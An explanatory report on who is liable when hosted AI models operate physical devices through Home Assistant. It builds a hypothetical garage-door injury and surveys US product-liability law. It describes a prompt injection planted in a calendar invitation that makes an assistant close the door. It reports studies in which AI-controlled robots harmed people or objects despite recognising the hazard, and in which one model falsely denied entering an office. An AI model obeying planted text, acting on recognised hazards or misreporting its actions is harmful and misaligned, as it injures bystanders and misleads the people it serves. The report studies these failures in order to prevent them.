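# Who is responsible when people connect AI models to physical devices: model providers, platforms, plugin authors and users

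## What happens when someone gives a hosted AI model control of a physical device?

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run large language models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet. A hosted model produces text, and other software can treat some of that text as a command to an actuator, a part that turns a signal into a physical effect, such as a motor, valve, lock or heating element. Householders and hobbyists now make these connections themselves, largely with free software and add-ons that volunteers publish. The people who supplied the components have usually never met, and if the finished system injures somebody, a court may have to decide which of them is liable.

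Home Assistant is an example of an integration platform, which is software that connects models, services and devices. It is free, runs on a computer in the user's home, and controls lights, heating, blinds and locks. The nonprofit Open Home Foundation owns Home Assistant, according to Releasebot's *Home Assistant Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the project's announcements. A separate company, Nabu Casa, sells optional online services and the official hardware.

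Before June 2024, users could chat with a model through Home Assistant, but the model could not operate anything. A release that month let models from OpenAI and Google control devices. Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home* (2024) warned that the output of AI models "cannot be completely trusted". In its worked example, a model skipped country songs on a music player, where a mistake would affect only one song. The developers also gave models the smallest of the platform's existing interfaces, which can operate devices and answer questions about them but cannot do administrative tasks, partly because a model is more likely to call the wrong function when it has many to choose from.

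### From a sentence to a motor

A spoken command starts at a small speaker that listens for a wake phrase. According to Releasebot, a television can set off this quick check by mistake, and the December 2026 release added an optional second check to catch such errors. Software then turns the speech into text and sends it first to Assist, the platform's own voice assistant, which uses no AI and matches the text against a list of known sentences.

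By default, the model receives only the requests that Assist can't handle itself. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) gives the example that Assist can handle "Turn on the kitchen light" alone, while "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" could go to the AI. A user can also send everything through the model, which Home Assistant's *Create a personality with AI* recommends for people who want their assistant to stay in character, for example as Santa Claus. The default keeps simple commands fast, but it also means that the model gets the vague requests, which are the easiest to misunderstand.

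For those requests, the platform assembles a message to the model provider, the company that offers the hosted model. It contains the user's words, standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. In an older copy of Home Assistant's code, the message also lists the name, area and current state of each device the assistant can access. One standing instruction in that code is to use the "turn on" tool to lock a lock and the "turn off" tool to unlock it, though a reader might well expect the reverse.

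The model answers with plain text or with a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out. A tool call might name the tool for closing things and give "garage door" as the target. The platform rejects the call if the tool isn't on its list, checks that the inputs have the right form, and then runs the command. Code written for that make of door opener translates the command into signals the opener accepts, and the motor turns. The platform sends the result back to the model, which may make another call; the sample code in Home Assistant's developer documentation allows ten rounds. Finally, the speaker reads out the model's final reply.

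The checks along this path only test whether a call is correctly written, so a well-formed call to close the intended door passes even if someone is standing in the doorway. Developers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and Home Assistant treats unlabelled tools as potentially destructive, but the labels mainly help the model choose when to call a tool. Unless the user has added another condition, only the model's judgement or a safety mechanism in the door can protect the person in the doorway.

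### Which devices a model can reach

In Home Assistant, making a device available to an assistant is called "exposing" it. Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* says that nothing is exposed until the user opts in. *Exposing entities to Assist*, also from Home Assistant, explains that voice commands might otherwise accidentally operate sensitive devices, such as locks and garage doors. *Best practices with Assist* also advises exposing as few devices as possible, but the reason it gives is that a long device list slows sentence matching and makes each request to a model more expensive.

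Some users report looser defaults than the official account describes. In the forum thread *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, Linwood reported that Assist had exposed one door lock but not another, when Linwood had expected it to expose neither, for security. Another thread, *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)*, describes more than 300 items exposed by default, so many that the model recited the list instead of answering. An older copy of Home Assistant's automated tests suggests stricter treatment of locks. When automatic exposure of new devices is switched on for Amazon's Alexa, a media player becomes available and a lock does not. Those tests don't cover garage doors. Two forum posts are weak evidence against the official account, and the posters' settings may explain what they found. But the posts are reason enough,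 after an accident, to check how the door came to be exposed before assuming that the homeowner chose to expose it.

Concern about burglary seems to have shaped at least one of the safeguards. The forum thread *Nabu Casa Alexa secure entities* quotes the platform's instructions for Google's voice assistant, which require a user to set a PIN before the assistant can open a lock or garage door. Closing needs no PIN, even though a closing garage door is a danger to anyone standing under it.

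A model can also control devices through scripts. A script is a sequence of actions that the user has saved under one name, and exposing it to the model makes it a tool the model can call directly. One called "goodnight" might turn off the lights, lock the front door and shut the garage. The model chooses a script by its name and description, so the user's wording matters a good deal. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* advises users to write the description as if for a capable assistant with no other context, covering what the script does, when to run it and what to tell the user afterwards. A script should also return a result, because without one the model may invent an outcome or assume the script failed.

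Instead of this restricted route, a user can connect an outside AI app, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI software use tools from other services. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes two built-in sets of tools. The Device control set can read and operate only exposed devices. The Home Assistant set can read everything in the home, including logs and history, and perform any action, but it requires an administrator's account.

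By default, the main address of a new connection on this route offers every set of tools, including sets that plugins add later, and the read-only option is off. An administrator who chose not to expose the garage door, but who connects Claude without changing these settings, still gives it a way to reach the door. However, Claude asks for permission before using a tool unless the user has told it to stop asking, and the user can limit its access by picking an address that offers only Device control. Home Assistant's *OpenAI* states that voice speakers cannot use the administrator's tools.

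Access has widened considerably since the cautious start in 2024. According to Releasebot, the December 2026 release lets an AI assistant add integrations and organise the devices in a home. Volunteers also offer broad access through *HA-MCP*, a community add-on that supplies 87 tools and prompts the user for an administrator's access token during setup.

### The five parties

A command like this involves five parties: the model provider, the platform, the plugin author, the device maker and the user. A plugin is an add-on that gives a platform or model a new ability (Home Assistant calls it an "integration"), and its author is often a volunteer. The device maker is the company that made the equipment being controlled.

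| Party | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The request, the tools on offer, the device details in the message | The model and its refusals | Service to an account, or a call that its own checks catch |
| Integration platform (its developers) | The published code and users' bug reports | Default settings, tools, warnings | Little in a particular home, except through an update |
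| Plugin author | The plugin's code and users' bug reports | How commands reach the device | Little in a particular home, except through an update |
| Device maker | Traffic through its own online service, if it runs one | The equipment, its sensors and its manual | Movement that breaches a limit built into the equipment |
| User | The home, the settings and the logs | Which parts to connect and what to expose | Nearly everything, by changing a setting or cutting the power |

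The copy of Home Assistant running in a house handles every command there, but it belongs to the householder and stores its data locally, so its developers cannot see what happens in the garage. The user would therefore hold most of the evidence about an accident. Releasebot describes a log, new in November 2026, that records each action with its target, time, cause and associated data. Less evidence may be available from the provider. According to Home Assistant, its option to have OpenAI store requests and responses for the customer to look up later is off by default. That setting does not determine what a provider keeps for its own purposes.

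Some plugins are checked more than others before they reach users. Employees and volunteer reviewers examine the code of built-in integrations, according to Home Assistant's *Core integration summary*. Community plugins run inside the platform in the same way, but the project does not make, test or support them, according to Home Assistant's *Apps and integrations*. Before installing one from the built-in Marketplace, the user must accept a notice about the risks. Community plugins can control devices that could cause harm, such as motorised gates. One plugin in a September 2026 listing from the Home Assistant Community forum covers a gate's opening, closing and safety beams. Plugin authors can also write tools that give models what Home Assistant calls "more advanced access" than the built-in interface does.

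The device maker is furthest from the conversation with the model and cannot tell why a command arrived. But because it designs the equipment, it can build in a safety limit, such as a cap on speed, force or heat, that the equipment enforces whatever the model outputs.

### Four legal terms

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person in the same position would have, and caused the injury as a result. Much of the argument in a negligence case is about what harm the defendant could have foreseen and how hard it would have been to prevent.

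Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for an injury caused by a defect in its product even if it took every sensible precaution. The injured person has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Product liability requires a defect. The defect may be in manufacturing, as when one door opener leaves the factory with a cracked gear, or in the design, as when every opener of that model closes with too much force. Missing or inadequate warnings can also count, such as a manual that doesn't explain how to align the safety sensor.

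Joint and several liability lets an injured person collect full damages from any one of the parties liable for the same harm. Suppose a court awards $100,000 and puts 80 per cent of the blame on a plugin author with no money and 20 per cent on a homeowner with insurance. The injured person can recover all $100,000 from the homeowner, who can then try to recover the plugin author's share.

### The garage door

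A hypothetical accident shows how these rules apply. A homeowner runs Home Assistant on a small computer at home. The maker of the garage-door opener offers a phone app but nothing for Home Assistant, so the homeowner installs a volunteer's plugin from the Marketplace and accepts the notice. The homeowner then exposes the door to Assist and connects a hosted model with the Device control tools.

The garage door opener has two protections of its own. Its motor reverses when the door meets resistance, and its obstruction sensor keeps the door from closing while something blocks a beam of light across the opening near the floor.

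One evening a neighbour comes to return a ladder and leans in under the raised door, with both feet still on the drive and clear of the beam. The door comes down, hits the neighbour's shoulder and reverses, but the blow knocks the neighbour onto the concrete and the fall breaks a wrist. The neighbour has no contract with any of the five parties and has not accepted any of their terms.

The cause differs in each of four variants.

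(a) The model misreads the situation. The homeowner has written in the model's instructions that the garage door must stay open while the garage's motion sensor detects someone. From indoors, the homeowner asks the assistant to close up for the night. The platform's message to the model includes the sensor's current reading, "detected". The model returns a call to close the door anyway, and the platform, the plugin and the opener carry it out correctly.

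(b) The plugin has a bug. The door is half open, and the homeowner sees the neighbour arrive and asks the assistant to get the door out of the way. The model correctly returns a call to open the door fully. But the plugin's author reversed the scale for the door's position in the latest update, so the opener receives an instruction to close. The platform's log shows a request to open.

(c) The homeowner has disabled the obstruction sensor. Low sun kept setting it off, so some weeks earlier the homeowner mounted its two halves face to face on a shelf, where nothing can come between them. This time the neighbour is standing in the doorway, where a correctly mounted sensor would have kept the door open. The garage has no motion sensor, and the model has no information that anyone is there. It gets an ordinary request to close the door and returns the usual call.

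(d) An outsider's text triggers the command. The homeowner has also connected the assistant to an online calendar, using the feature described in Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol Client*. The homeowner had to select the calendar's tools before the assistant could use them, and left Device control selected too. A stranger sends a calendar invitation and writes in its description that any AI assistant reading it should shut the garage door. When the homeowner asks what is on tomorrow, the model reads the invitation and treats the stranger's sentence as an instruction. This kind of attack is known as prompt injection. The model returns a valid call to close the door, although nobody in the house has asked for that.

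## How do connected models cause physical harm, and who could have prevented it?

In variant (a) of the garage accident, the model closes the door even though the platform has just sent it a sensor reading that shows someone inside. Between September and December 2026, several groups of researchers published tests in which current models made similar mistakes. The models controlled robots, not door openers, and the researchers mostly chose situations that were likely to go wrong. The results help explain how models fail, but they can't be used to estimate how likely an accident is in a home.

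### Tests on simulated and real robots

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested Anthropic's five latest generally available Claude models on six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written versions, but when controlling the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected it had.

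The researchers designed these experiments to bring out failures, and they warn that the results do not reflect real-world rates. The gap between the written and simulated versions is more informative than either figure alone, because the situations were the same. The false denials also matter after an accident, because a homeowner who asks the assistant why the door closed could get a wrong answer even when the platform's log is right.

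Robocurve, which develops tests for AI-controlled robots, ran a test called RoboHarm on real machines. It published the first results on 18 September 2026, and Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) describes them in detail. Three AI systems took turns controlling a pair of robot arms with grippers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 are general-purpose models and issued tool calls. The third system, MolmoAct2 from the research institute Ai2, turns instructions and camera images directly into robot movements.

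Each system received each of five instructions 20 times, for 300 trials in all. One instruction was to stab "the thing that's not the bread" when a knife, a loaf and a baby doll were on the table. The other four were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, put a screwdriver into a toaster, put a power bank into a pot of water, and pour the contents of containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. Several instructions did not mention the danger, so the system had to work it out from the objects.

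The systems explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 22 of the 300 trials. Fable accounted for 20 of those refusals, all on the doll task, where it refused every time. On the other four tasks, it completed 34 of 80 trials, including 16 of the 20 with the compressed-air can. Astra made the other two refusals and completed 60 of its 100 trials. The figure in the title of Downing (2026), *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, is the share of trials in which Astra at least tried. MolmoAct2 completed only six trials, but it cannot refuse in words, and much of its poor score came from clumsiness.

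Robocurve ran only 20 trials per task and system, and used only one wording for each instruction. Popular AI adds that the surviving documentation does not fully establish whether every appliance had power or what the containers held. The results therefore show what the systems attempted, but do not prove that each attempt created an actual hazard.

In October, researchers from Robocurve and the University of California, Los Angeles published a larger version. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) kept the five tasks and varied how seven models took part. When a user named the objects and asked for step-by-step instructions in text, the models refused 73 per cent of the time. When the models controlled simulated arms using camera images, they refused 19 per cent of the time. Six of the models then controlled the real arms in the same way and refused in 18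 per cent of 612 trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused all of the text requests but never refused when controlling the real arms.

The researchers gave the models the same list of objects in both settings to test whether they had failed to recognise them. When the models were told in text that they were controlling a robot and asked for a plan, they refused to put the power bank in water in 68 of 70 samples. When they had the list and controlled the simulated arms, they never refused that task or the burner and toaster tasks, so missing information cannot explain the difference.

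Models are not always more cautious in chat than when they control a robot, and their chat responses are a poor guide to what they will do with a motor. Both Claude models in the October study agreed to every ordinary text request about stabbing the doll, though Fable had refused all 20 such trials on the robot in September. On the real robot, three models that set the angle of each joint, instead of the position of the gripper, refused 41 per cent of 252 trials. This was partly because Astra declined the toaster task half the time, as it could not check that the toaster was cold and disconnected.

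Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they again used one wording per task and few trials for each combination, and that an AI model labelled the simulated runs. They also point out that a model may refuse more often when it recognises a test, which would make refusals even rarer outside the laboratory.

### Why the models went ahead

The most common failure in the real-robot transcripts was misidentifying an object. The two Sol models described the doll as a white bag or a bag of food. In other trials, a model named the object correctly but did not work out what would happen. Fable read the bleach and ammonia labels in 21 of 22 trials with gripper control, but still tried to pour in 18 of those 21. The models never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in the 174 runs where they went along with the burner task, although the same models raise these dangers in text. In a few cases, a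 model recognised the object and carried on. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified the doll in three attempts and stabbed it anyway, once continuing "to make the stab unambiguous".

Only 12 of the 214 safety refusals came after a task had begun, and in 11 of those the warning sign was already legible in the first image. Sun and colleagues infer that models check for danger once, at the start, and rarely again. This matters for a garage door, which takes several seconds to close, long enough for somebody to step under it. A model working through Home Assistant is even less able to react, because it issues one call and receives nothing more until the platform returns a result.

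"Close up for the night" is a more ordinary request than asking a robot to stab something. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) is closer to the garage case. It simulates 91 hazardous household scenes and 12 safe ones to test how models handle harmless instructions that can become dangerous because of what is in the scene, such as closing a microwave while a cat sits in the path of its door. When asked directly, ten of twelve general-purpose models judged more than 87 per cent of the hazardous instructions to be risky, but only two of the twelve refused in more than 70 per cent of runs when they controlled the robot. Harm was most common when only the image showed the hazard, and in about half of the harmful runs the model never mentioned the hazard or the victim.

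Pappas, a researcher quoted in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, explains why training a model for chat may not prepare it to control a robot safely. A chatbot can treat a request for bomb-making instructions as dangerous wherever it comes from. A robot asked to pour hot water has to judge the situation as well as the request, because pouring it into a mug is fine but pouring it on someone's hand is harmful.

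Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the models notice. *SayDo* (2026), which compares models' behaviour in text and in robot control, concludes that they mostly notice the hazard and act anyway. That would make the problem easier to treat with training, since the model already has the relevant knowledge. If a model misses the cat altogether, better cameras or sensors may help more. In variant (a), the message itself contains the warning word "detected", so a failure of perception is unlikely. In the most similar RoboHarm failure, Fable read the labels on the bottles and still tried to pour.

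The control software might also have affected the results. *SayDo* reports running an earlier version of the test on one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, through two control programs, one of which was Inspect Robots, the framework that Robocurve also uses. Twenty-three runs were unsafe only with one program and 29 only with the other, a difference small enough to be chance. This gives some reason to attribute the unsafe behaviour to the model.

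In one of the less discussed settings in the October study, the model saw no images and wrote a short program from a fixed set of robot commands. A home assistant is closer to this setting than to a robot with cameras, since Home Assistant also offers the model a fixed set of tools. The models refused 25 per cent of the hazardous tasks in this setting. A household model also depends on the sensors its owner has connected, so in variant (c) even a perfectly careful model would have no reason to keep the door open.

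### Commands from outsiders

Robot tests of this kind assume that the person giving the instructions is the rightful user. In August 2025, security researchers showed that text from an outsider could make assistants running on Google's Gemini model operate home appliances. Their 14 attacks, which also included spam, data theft and unapproved video streaming, used malicious text in material such as emails, calendar invitations and shared documents.

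The researchers rated 73 per cent of the threats they analysed as a high to critical risk to users. This rating does not mean that 73 per cent of attacks succeed or that most homes are in danger. They reported the findings to Google, which deployed defences aimed specifically at these attacks. The researchers estimated that defences could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

*Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had made progress on this problem with Claude Haiku 5.5. Two months later, the same model brought the toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Resisting a stranger's instructions and judging a rightful user's instructions well are evidently separate abilities, and a provider may improve one without the other.

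### Counting real accidents

None of these experiments measured how often connected models injure people or damage property in ordinary homes, and a reliable count would be hard to make. After the neighbour's fall, a hospital would treat a broken wrist and an insurer might record a claim about a garage door, but neither would have much reason to ask whether a model had sent the command. The model provider would have, at most, a record of a valid tool call, which wouldn't show that anyone was hurt. The homeowner has the log but may not want to publish it.

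For that reason, a short list of known accidents would be weak evidence that such accidents are rare. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many homes let a hosted model move something dangerous, and that information is in the settings of individual homes. The laboratory results do not provide an accident rate either. A model that fails in 30 per cent of difficult simulations might control lamps for years without hurting anybody, because most mistakes with a lamp are harmless.

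### Five kinds of failure

The tests and the garage accident suggest five kinds of failure. For each, we can ask who could have prevented the injury with the least expense, effort and inconvenience. Lawyers and economists call that party the cheapest cost avoider. The answer often influences what a court or legislature considers reasonable, but it doesn't settle who is liable.

| Failure | Variant | Cheapest precaution | Who could take it |
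|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | (a) | A programmed check of the motion sensor | The user, or the platform if it supplied the check ready-made |
| Plugin error | (b) | A test of which way the door moves | The plugin author |
| User's choice | (c) | Shading or repositioning the obstruction sensor | The user |
| Outsider's interference | (d) | A request for confirmation before the door moves | The platform |
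| Missing safety limit | (a), (b) and (d) | A warning signal or wider sensor coverage | The device maker |

**Model error.** The provider could try to train mistakes like the one in variant (a) out of the model, and an improvement would reach every customer at once. *SayDo* hypothesizes that modest amounts of safety training on physical tasks may help. However, a model that refused every request with any conceivable danger would be useless for running a house.

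The homeowner could have prevented this accident in a few minutes by putting the rule about the motion sensor in a script rather than in the model's instructions. The script would have closed the door only if the sensor showed that the garage was clear, and the model would have been able to run the script but not to control the door directly. The platform would then have enforced the rule whatever the model returned. *SayDo* proposes a similar safeguard for robots, a monitor that checks each command before the robot carries it out.

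It seems harsh, though, to blame this failure mainly on the homeowner, who foresaw the danger and wrote a sensible rule. Many people would not realise that an instruction to a model is a much weaker safeguard than a condition in a script. Home Assistant's developers knew this, since they warned in 2024 against fully trusting a model's output. If they built a check for people into the standard tool for closing doors, owners with a suitable sensor would not have to create their own. That probably makes the platform the cheapest cost avoider across thousands of garages, even though the homeowner is for any single one.

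**Plugin error.** In variant (b), the model correctly asked for the door to open, but the plugin's reversed scale made it close. Neither a better model nor a script that checks for people before closing the door would have helped. The plugin's author could have caught the error by asking a half-open door to open fully and watching it, or by writing an automated test that compares the request with the signal sent to the opener. The homeowner could have tried the door after the update, but would have to do so after every update to every plugin. If a plugin is malicious, testing by its author is no protection, so others have to screen it.

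**User's choice.** In variant (c), the homeowner removed a working safeguard because low sun caused false alarms. A shade costing a few dollars might have prevented these, as might swapping the sensor's two halves so that the receiver faced away from the sun. Neither the model provider nor the plugin author could tell that the sensor was on a shelf. The device maker had more influence, because people are more likely to bypass a sensor that often stops the door for no reason.

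Users also choose the model, which can matter a great deal. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) put models in charge of a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. But householders have little information to help them choose. Someone who judged GPT-5.6 Sol by its refusals in the RoboHarm text requests would have thought it exceptionally careful. Providers can test models in physical settings and publish the results far more cheaply than each customer can.

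The stranger who wrote the invitation in variant (d) is more to blame than anyone else in any of the variants, but may be impossible to identify. The homeowner could have avoided the attack by using one assistant for the calendar and another for the house. This takes little effort, but the homeowner would have to know that a calendar entry can contain instructions a model might follow.

Google was in a good position to respond to the 2025 findings because it runs both the Gemini model and the assistants that use it. In the hobbyist's garage, nobody has that much control. The provider can make the model more resistant to such attacks, but the platform decides which tools appear beside the calendar text. The platform could ask for confirmation before moving a door whenever the model has just read something from outside the home. Frequent prompts would irritate people, and some would switch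 them off, so the platform would do better to keep them for doors, locks and heaters. The existing PIN for Google's voice assistant would not have stopped this attack because it covers only opening.

**Missing safety limit.** The opener worked as designed in variants (a), (b) and (d), but its beam missed the leaning neighbour and its motor reversed only after the impact. If a light and a buzzer had come on for a few seconds before any remote closing, the neighbour might have stepped back. Sensors at several heights would have protected the neighbour better but cost more.

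These are independent safety limits, which Popular AI recommends placing below the model so that they work even when the model makes a bad decision. Anthropic also addresses them in its rules for customers. Their advantage over a platform check is clearest in variant (b), where the error arose after the command left the platform and only the opener could still have prevented the injury.

Independent certification is another way to get such limits into equipment. Lindahl (2025) reported that an earlier study of robots running on language models called for certification like that in aviation and medicine. Certifiers could test a complete robot that one company sells, but they would struggle with a garage whose owner has combined an opener, a volunteer's plugin and a hosted model in a way that perhaps nobody else has. They could still test the opener and require it to close safely when the command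 comes from someone who can't see the door. The maker has reason to expect such commands, because its own phone app already allows them.

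## In US and English law, is a supplier liable for what others build with its model or plugin?

The neighbour with the broken wrist would probably sue the homeowner first, but may also want to sue the suppliers of the model, the platform, the plugin and the opener. Strict liability is attractive because the neighbour would not have to prove that anyone was careless. In the United States this is mostly state law, so the answer may depend on which state the garage is in. Judges often start from the Restatements, which are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. A Restatement does not bind a court until the court adopts it, but many courts have adopted large parts.

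The neighbour can sue despite having bought nothing. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces this to *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case after which even an injured pedestrian could sue a carmaker over a defective car. But the neighbour must show that the thing that failed was a "product" and that the defendant supplied it commercially.

### Products, services and sellers

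The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Services do not count, even when the customer pays for them. A garage-door opener is plainly a product, but a hosted model is a much harder case because the customer receives its answers without ever receiving a copy of the model.

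Older cases consider whether information can be a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, people fell severely ill after eating mushrooms they had picked with the help of a published guide. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claims against the publisher because a book's ideas are not a product, though its paper and print may be. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because a pilot uses a chart much like a physical instrument. Sharkey asks whether an AI system that misidentifies a mushroom is more like the guide or the chart, and doubts that the form of the information should decide the question.

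A tool call seems closer to the chart, because the platform carries out the command to close the door without anyone having to read it and be persuaded. It leaves even less room for human judgment than a chart does, since a pilot can look out of the window and may notice an error. The neighbour's claim is therefore hard to describe as a complaint about ideas, although the provider could still argue that it sells a service.

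The leading ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots in the Character.AI app, killed himself. The company argued that its app was a service. The judge held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in it, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the failure to confirm users' ages and the decision to give the chatbots human mannerisms.

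*Brookes v. Lyft*, one of the decisions the judge relied on, is closer to the garage because software was blamed for a physical injury to somebody who was not using it. A Lyft driver's car hit the plaintiff, who said the design of the company's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court treated the app as a product.

*Garcia* helps the neighbour's case but does not decide it. The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, and other courts don't have to follow her. She surveyed earlier cases and found courts divided over whether to treat social media as a product. One California judge had said Facebook was more like a service, while another had allowed product liability claims over particular functions of several platforms. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, describes a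 trend towards asking what software does and how its maker designed it.

Model providers are contesting that trend. On 3 February 2026, a California judge grouped a series of suits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court, 2026), but that name does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In one of the suits, *Raine*, the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service", a description that would be decisive if a court accepted it, according to the National Law Review.

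OpenAI has taken the same position in Florida, where people have sued it over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports its argument that ChatGPT cannot be a product. Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuited to product liability claims (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). In April, a federal judge in San Francisco let another strict liability and negligence suit against OpenAI go ahead, but the judge was deciding whether the suit should wait for a related state case, not whether ChatGPT is a product (Daily Journal, 2026).

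Sharkey would instead ask whether the supplier mass-produced the software, so that one flaw could harm many people. The Restatement already makes a similar distinction, treating mass-market software as a good and custom software as a service. By this test, a general-purpose model looks like a product, since every customer starts with the same one. The assistant in the house is tailored by written instructions and a list of devices, but the homeowner supplied those, not the provider.

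Even if a plugin is a product, its author may not be strictly liable for it, because strict liability applies to people in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products. In an example from an older Restatement, someone who occasionally sells a neighbour a jar of jam is not strictly liable for it. A volunteer who publishes a free garage-door plugin has an even stronger case for exemption because they have sold nothing.

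A company that gives away samples to promote its other business can be strictly liable for them, and the same would probably apply to a free plugin that an opener's maker published to sell more openers. The platform is harder to classify, because a nonprofit foundation gives Home Assistant away but Nabu Casa sells services and hardware that depend on it. If the homeowner bought the small computer from Nabu Casa with the software installed, the neighbour could point to an ordinary commercial sale. If the homeowner downloaded the software onto an old laptop, the neighbour would have to argue that the free copy promotes the paid services.

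### When each part works but the whole is dangerous

A supplier whose software counts as a product can still reply that its own part was sound and that the homeowner combined the parts badly. US courts deal with this defence through the component parts doctrine, which section 5 of the Restatement (Third) sets out. A commercial supplier of a component is liable for harm caused by the finished product in either of two situations:

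- The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

The Supreme Court of Tennessee's decision in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) illustrates this well, and its facts resemble those of the garage. Komatsu made metal presses for a microwave-oven factory. Each press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stopped the line when interrupted. The factory's layout put an unloading robot inside the beam of the last press, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. A worker reached through the disabled curtain to remove a piece of scrap. A colleague who could not see him restarted the line, and the press crushed the worker's hand.

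A federal trial court found for Komatsu because its presses were not unreasonably dangerous when they left its factory. The appeals court then asked Tennessee's highest court whether state law included the component parts doctrine. That court said it did, adopted section 5, and noted that every court that had considered the doctrine had accepted it. California applies much the same rule, according to the sources quoted in CACI, the state's standard civil jury instructions.

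The rule exists mainly for practical reasons. A supplier liable for every finished product would need experts to examine machines it had no part in designing, and would have to raise its prices to pay them. This reasoning applies very well to a model provider, which has a vast number of customers and receives no plans from them showing what they are building.

The rule also fits the garage case less well because the Restatement's official comment assumes that some other business is already responsible for the integrated product. The factory in *Davis* was assembling a line for its own use, but it was still a manufacturer with engineers. In the garage, the integrator is a householder who followed instructions on a website. A court that followed the reason for the rule might hesitate to give the suppliers full protection when no professional is responsible for the assembled system, though section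 5 makes no such exception.

### Does writing the instructions count as taking part?

Model providers publish guides to tool calls, and platforms publish guides to exposing devices. The neighbour could argue that a company which explains how to connect a model to a door has taken part in connecting it.

General documentation probably doesn't count as substantial participation. According to the comment quoted in *Davis*, providing technical services or advice about a component does not, "by itself, constitute substantial participation". Its examples of substantial participation are designing a component specially for the finished product, helping to change the product to accept the component, and playing a substantial role in choosing which component to use. A supplier that only builds a part to its buyer's specifications is also outside the exception.

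A court may treat a supplier that contributes to a particular product differently from one that only makes its technology publicly available, as the claim against Google in *Garcia* shows. The mother argued that Google had supplied a component of the Character.AI app. The judge said that Character.AI's use of technology Google had made publicly available would not be enough. She compared it to an earlier case in which makers of generic drugs had copied a brand-name company's label, which did not make the brand-name company a component supplier. But she let the claim continue because the mother also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and had provided computing equipment without which the app could not exist. The judge contrasted this with a case in which a car seat maker had worked with the carmaker on the design of the seats but had not substantially participated in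 the design of the car.

A provider that publishes sample code for switching on a lamp therefore looks safe under section 5. The exception could well apply if its engineers worked with an opener's maker to adapt the model's tools to that opener. It might also apply if the provider published and maintained its own integration for a named model of opener, since it would then be designing a particular combination, not just giving advice.

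Home Assistant's developers are more exposed to liability than the provider on this point. They designed how any model operates any door, although they did not choose this homeowner's opener or make it available to the assistant. The platform is arguably not a component at all, because it does most of the integrating. If it counts as a product, the neighbour may do better to argue that the platform's own design is defective because it does not check whether anyone is in the way. Section 5 would then not protect the developers, because the first of its two grounds for liability is a defective component.

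### Warnings about parts that others add

Under another comment to section 5, a supplier generally has to warn only about the risks of its own product, as Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* explains. But even if a component is sound, it may still need a warning about the products people use with it.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Manufacturers had supplied the Navy with pumps, blowers and turbines that needed asbestos to work, often without the asbestos. The Navy added it, and two veterans exposed to it developed cancer. The manufacturers argued that they should not be liable for parts they had neither made nor installed.

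By six votes to three, the Court held that a manufacturer has a duty to warn when three conditions are met: its product requires the added part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger. A product "requires" a part if the manufacturer tells people to add it, if the manufacturer installs such a part knowing that it will need replacing with a similar one, or if the product would be useless without it. The Court rejected a wider rule under which a manufacturer would have to warn about any combination it could foresee. Many products can be used with numerous others, and a manufacturer that tried to warn about every combination would overwhelm its customers with warnings.

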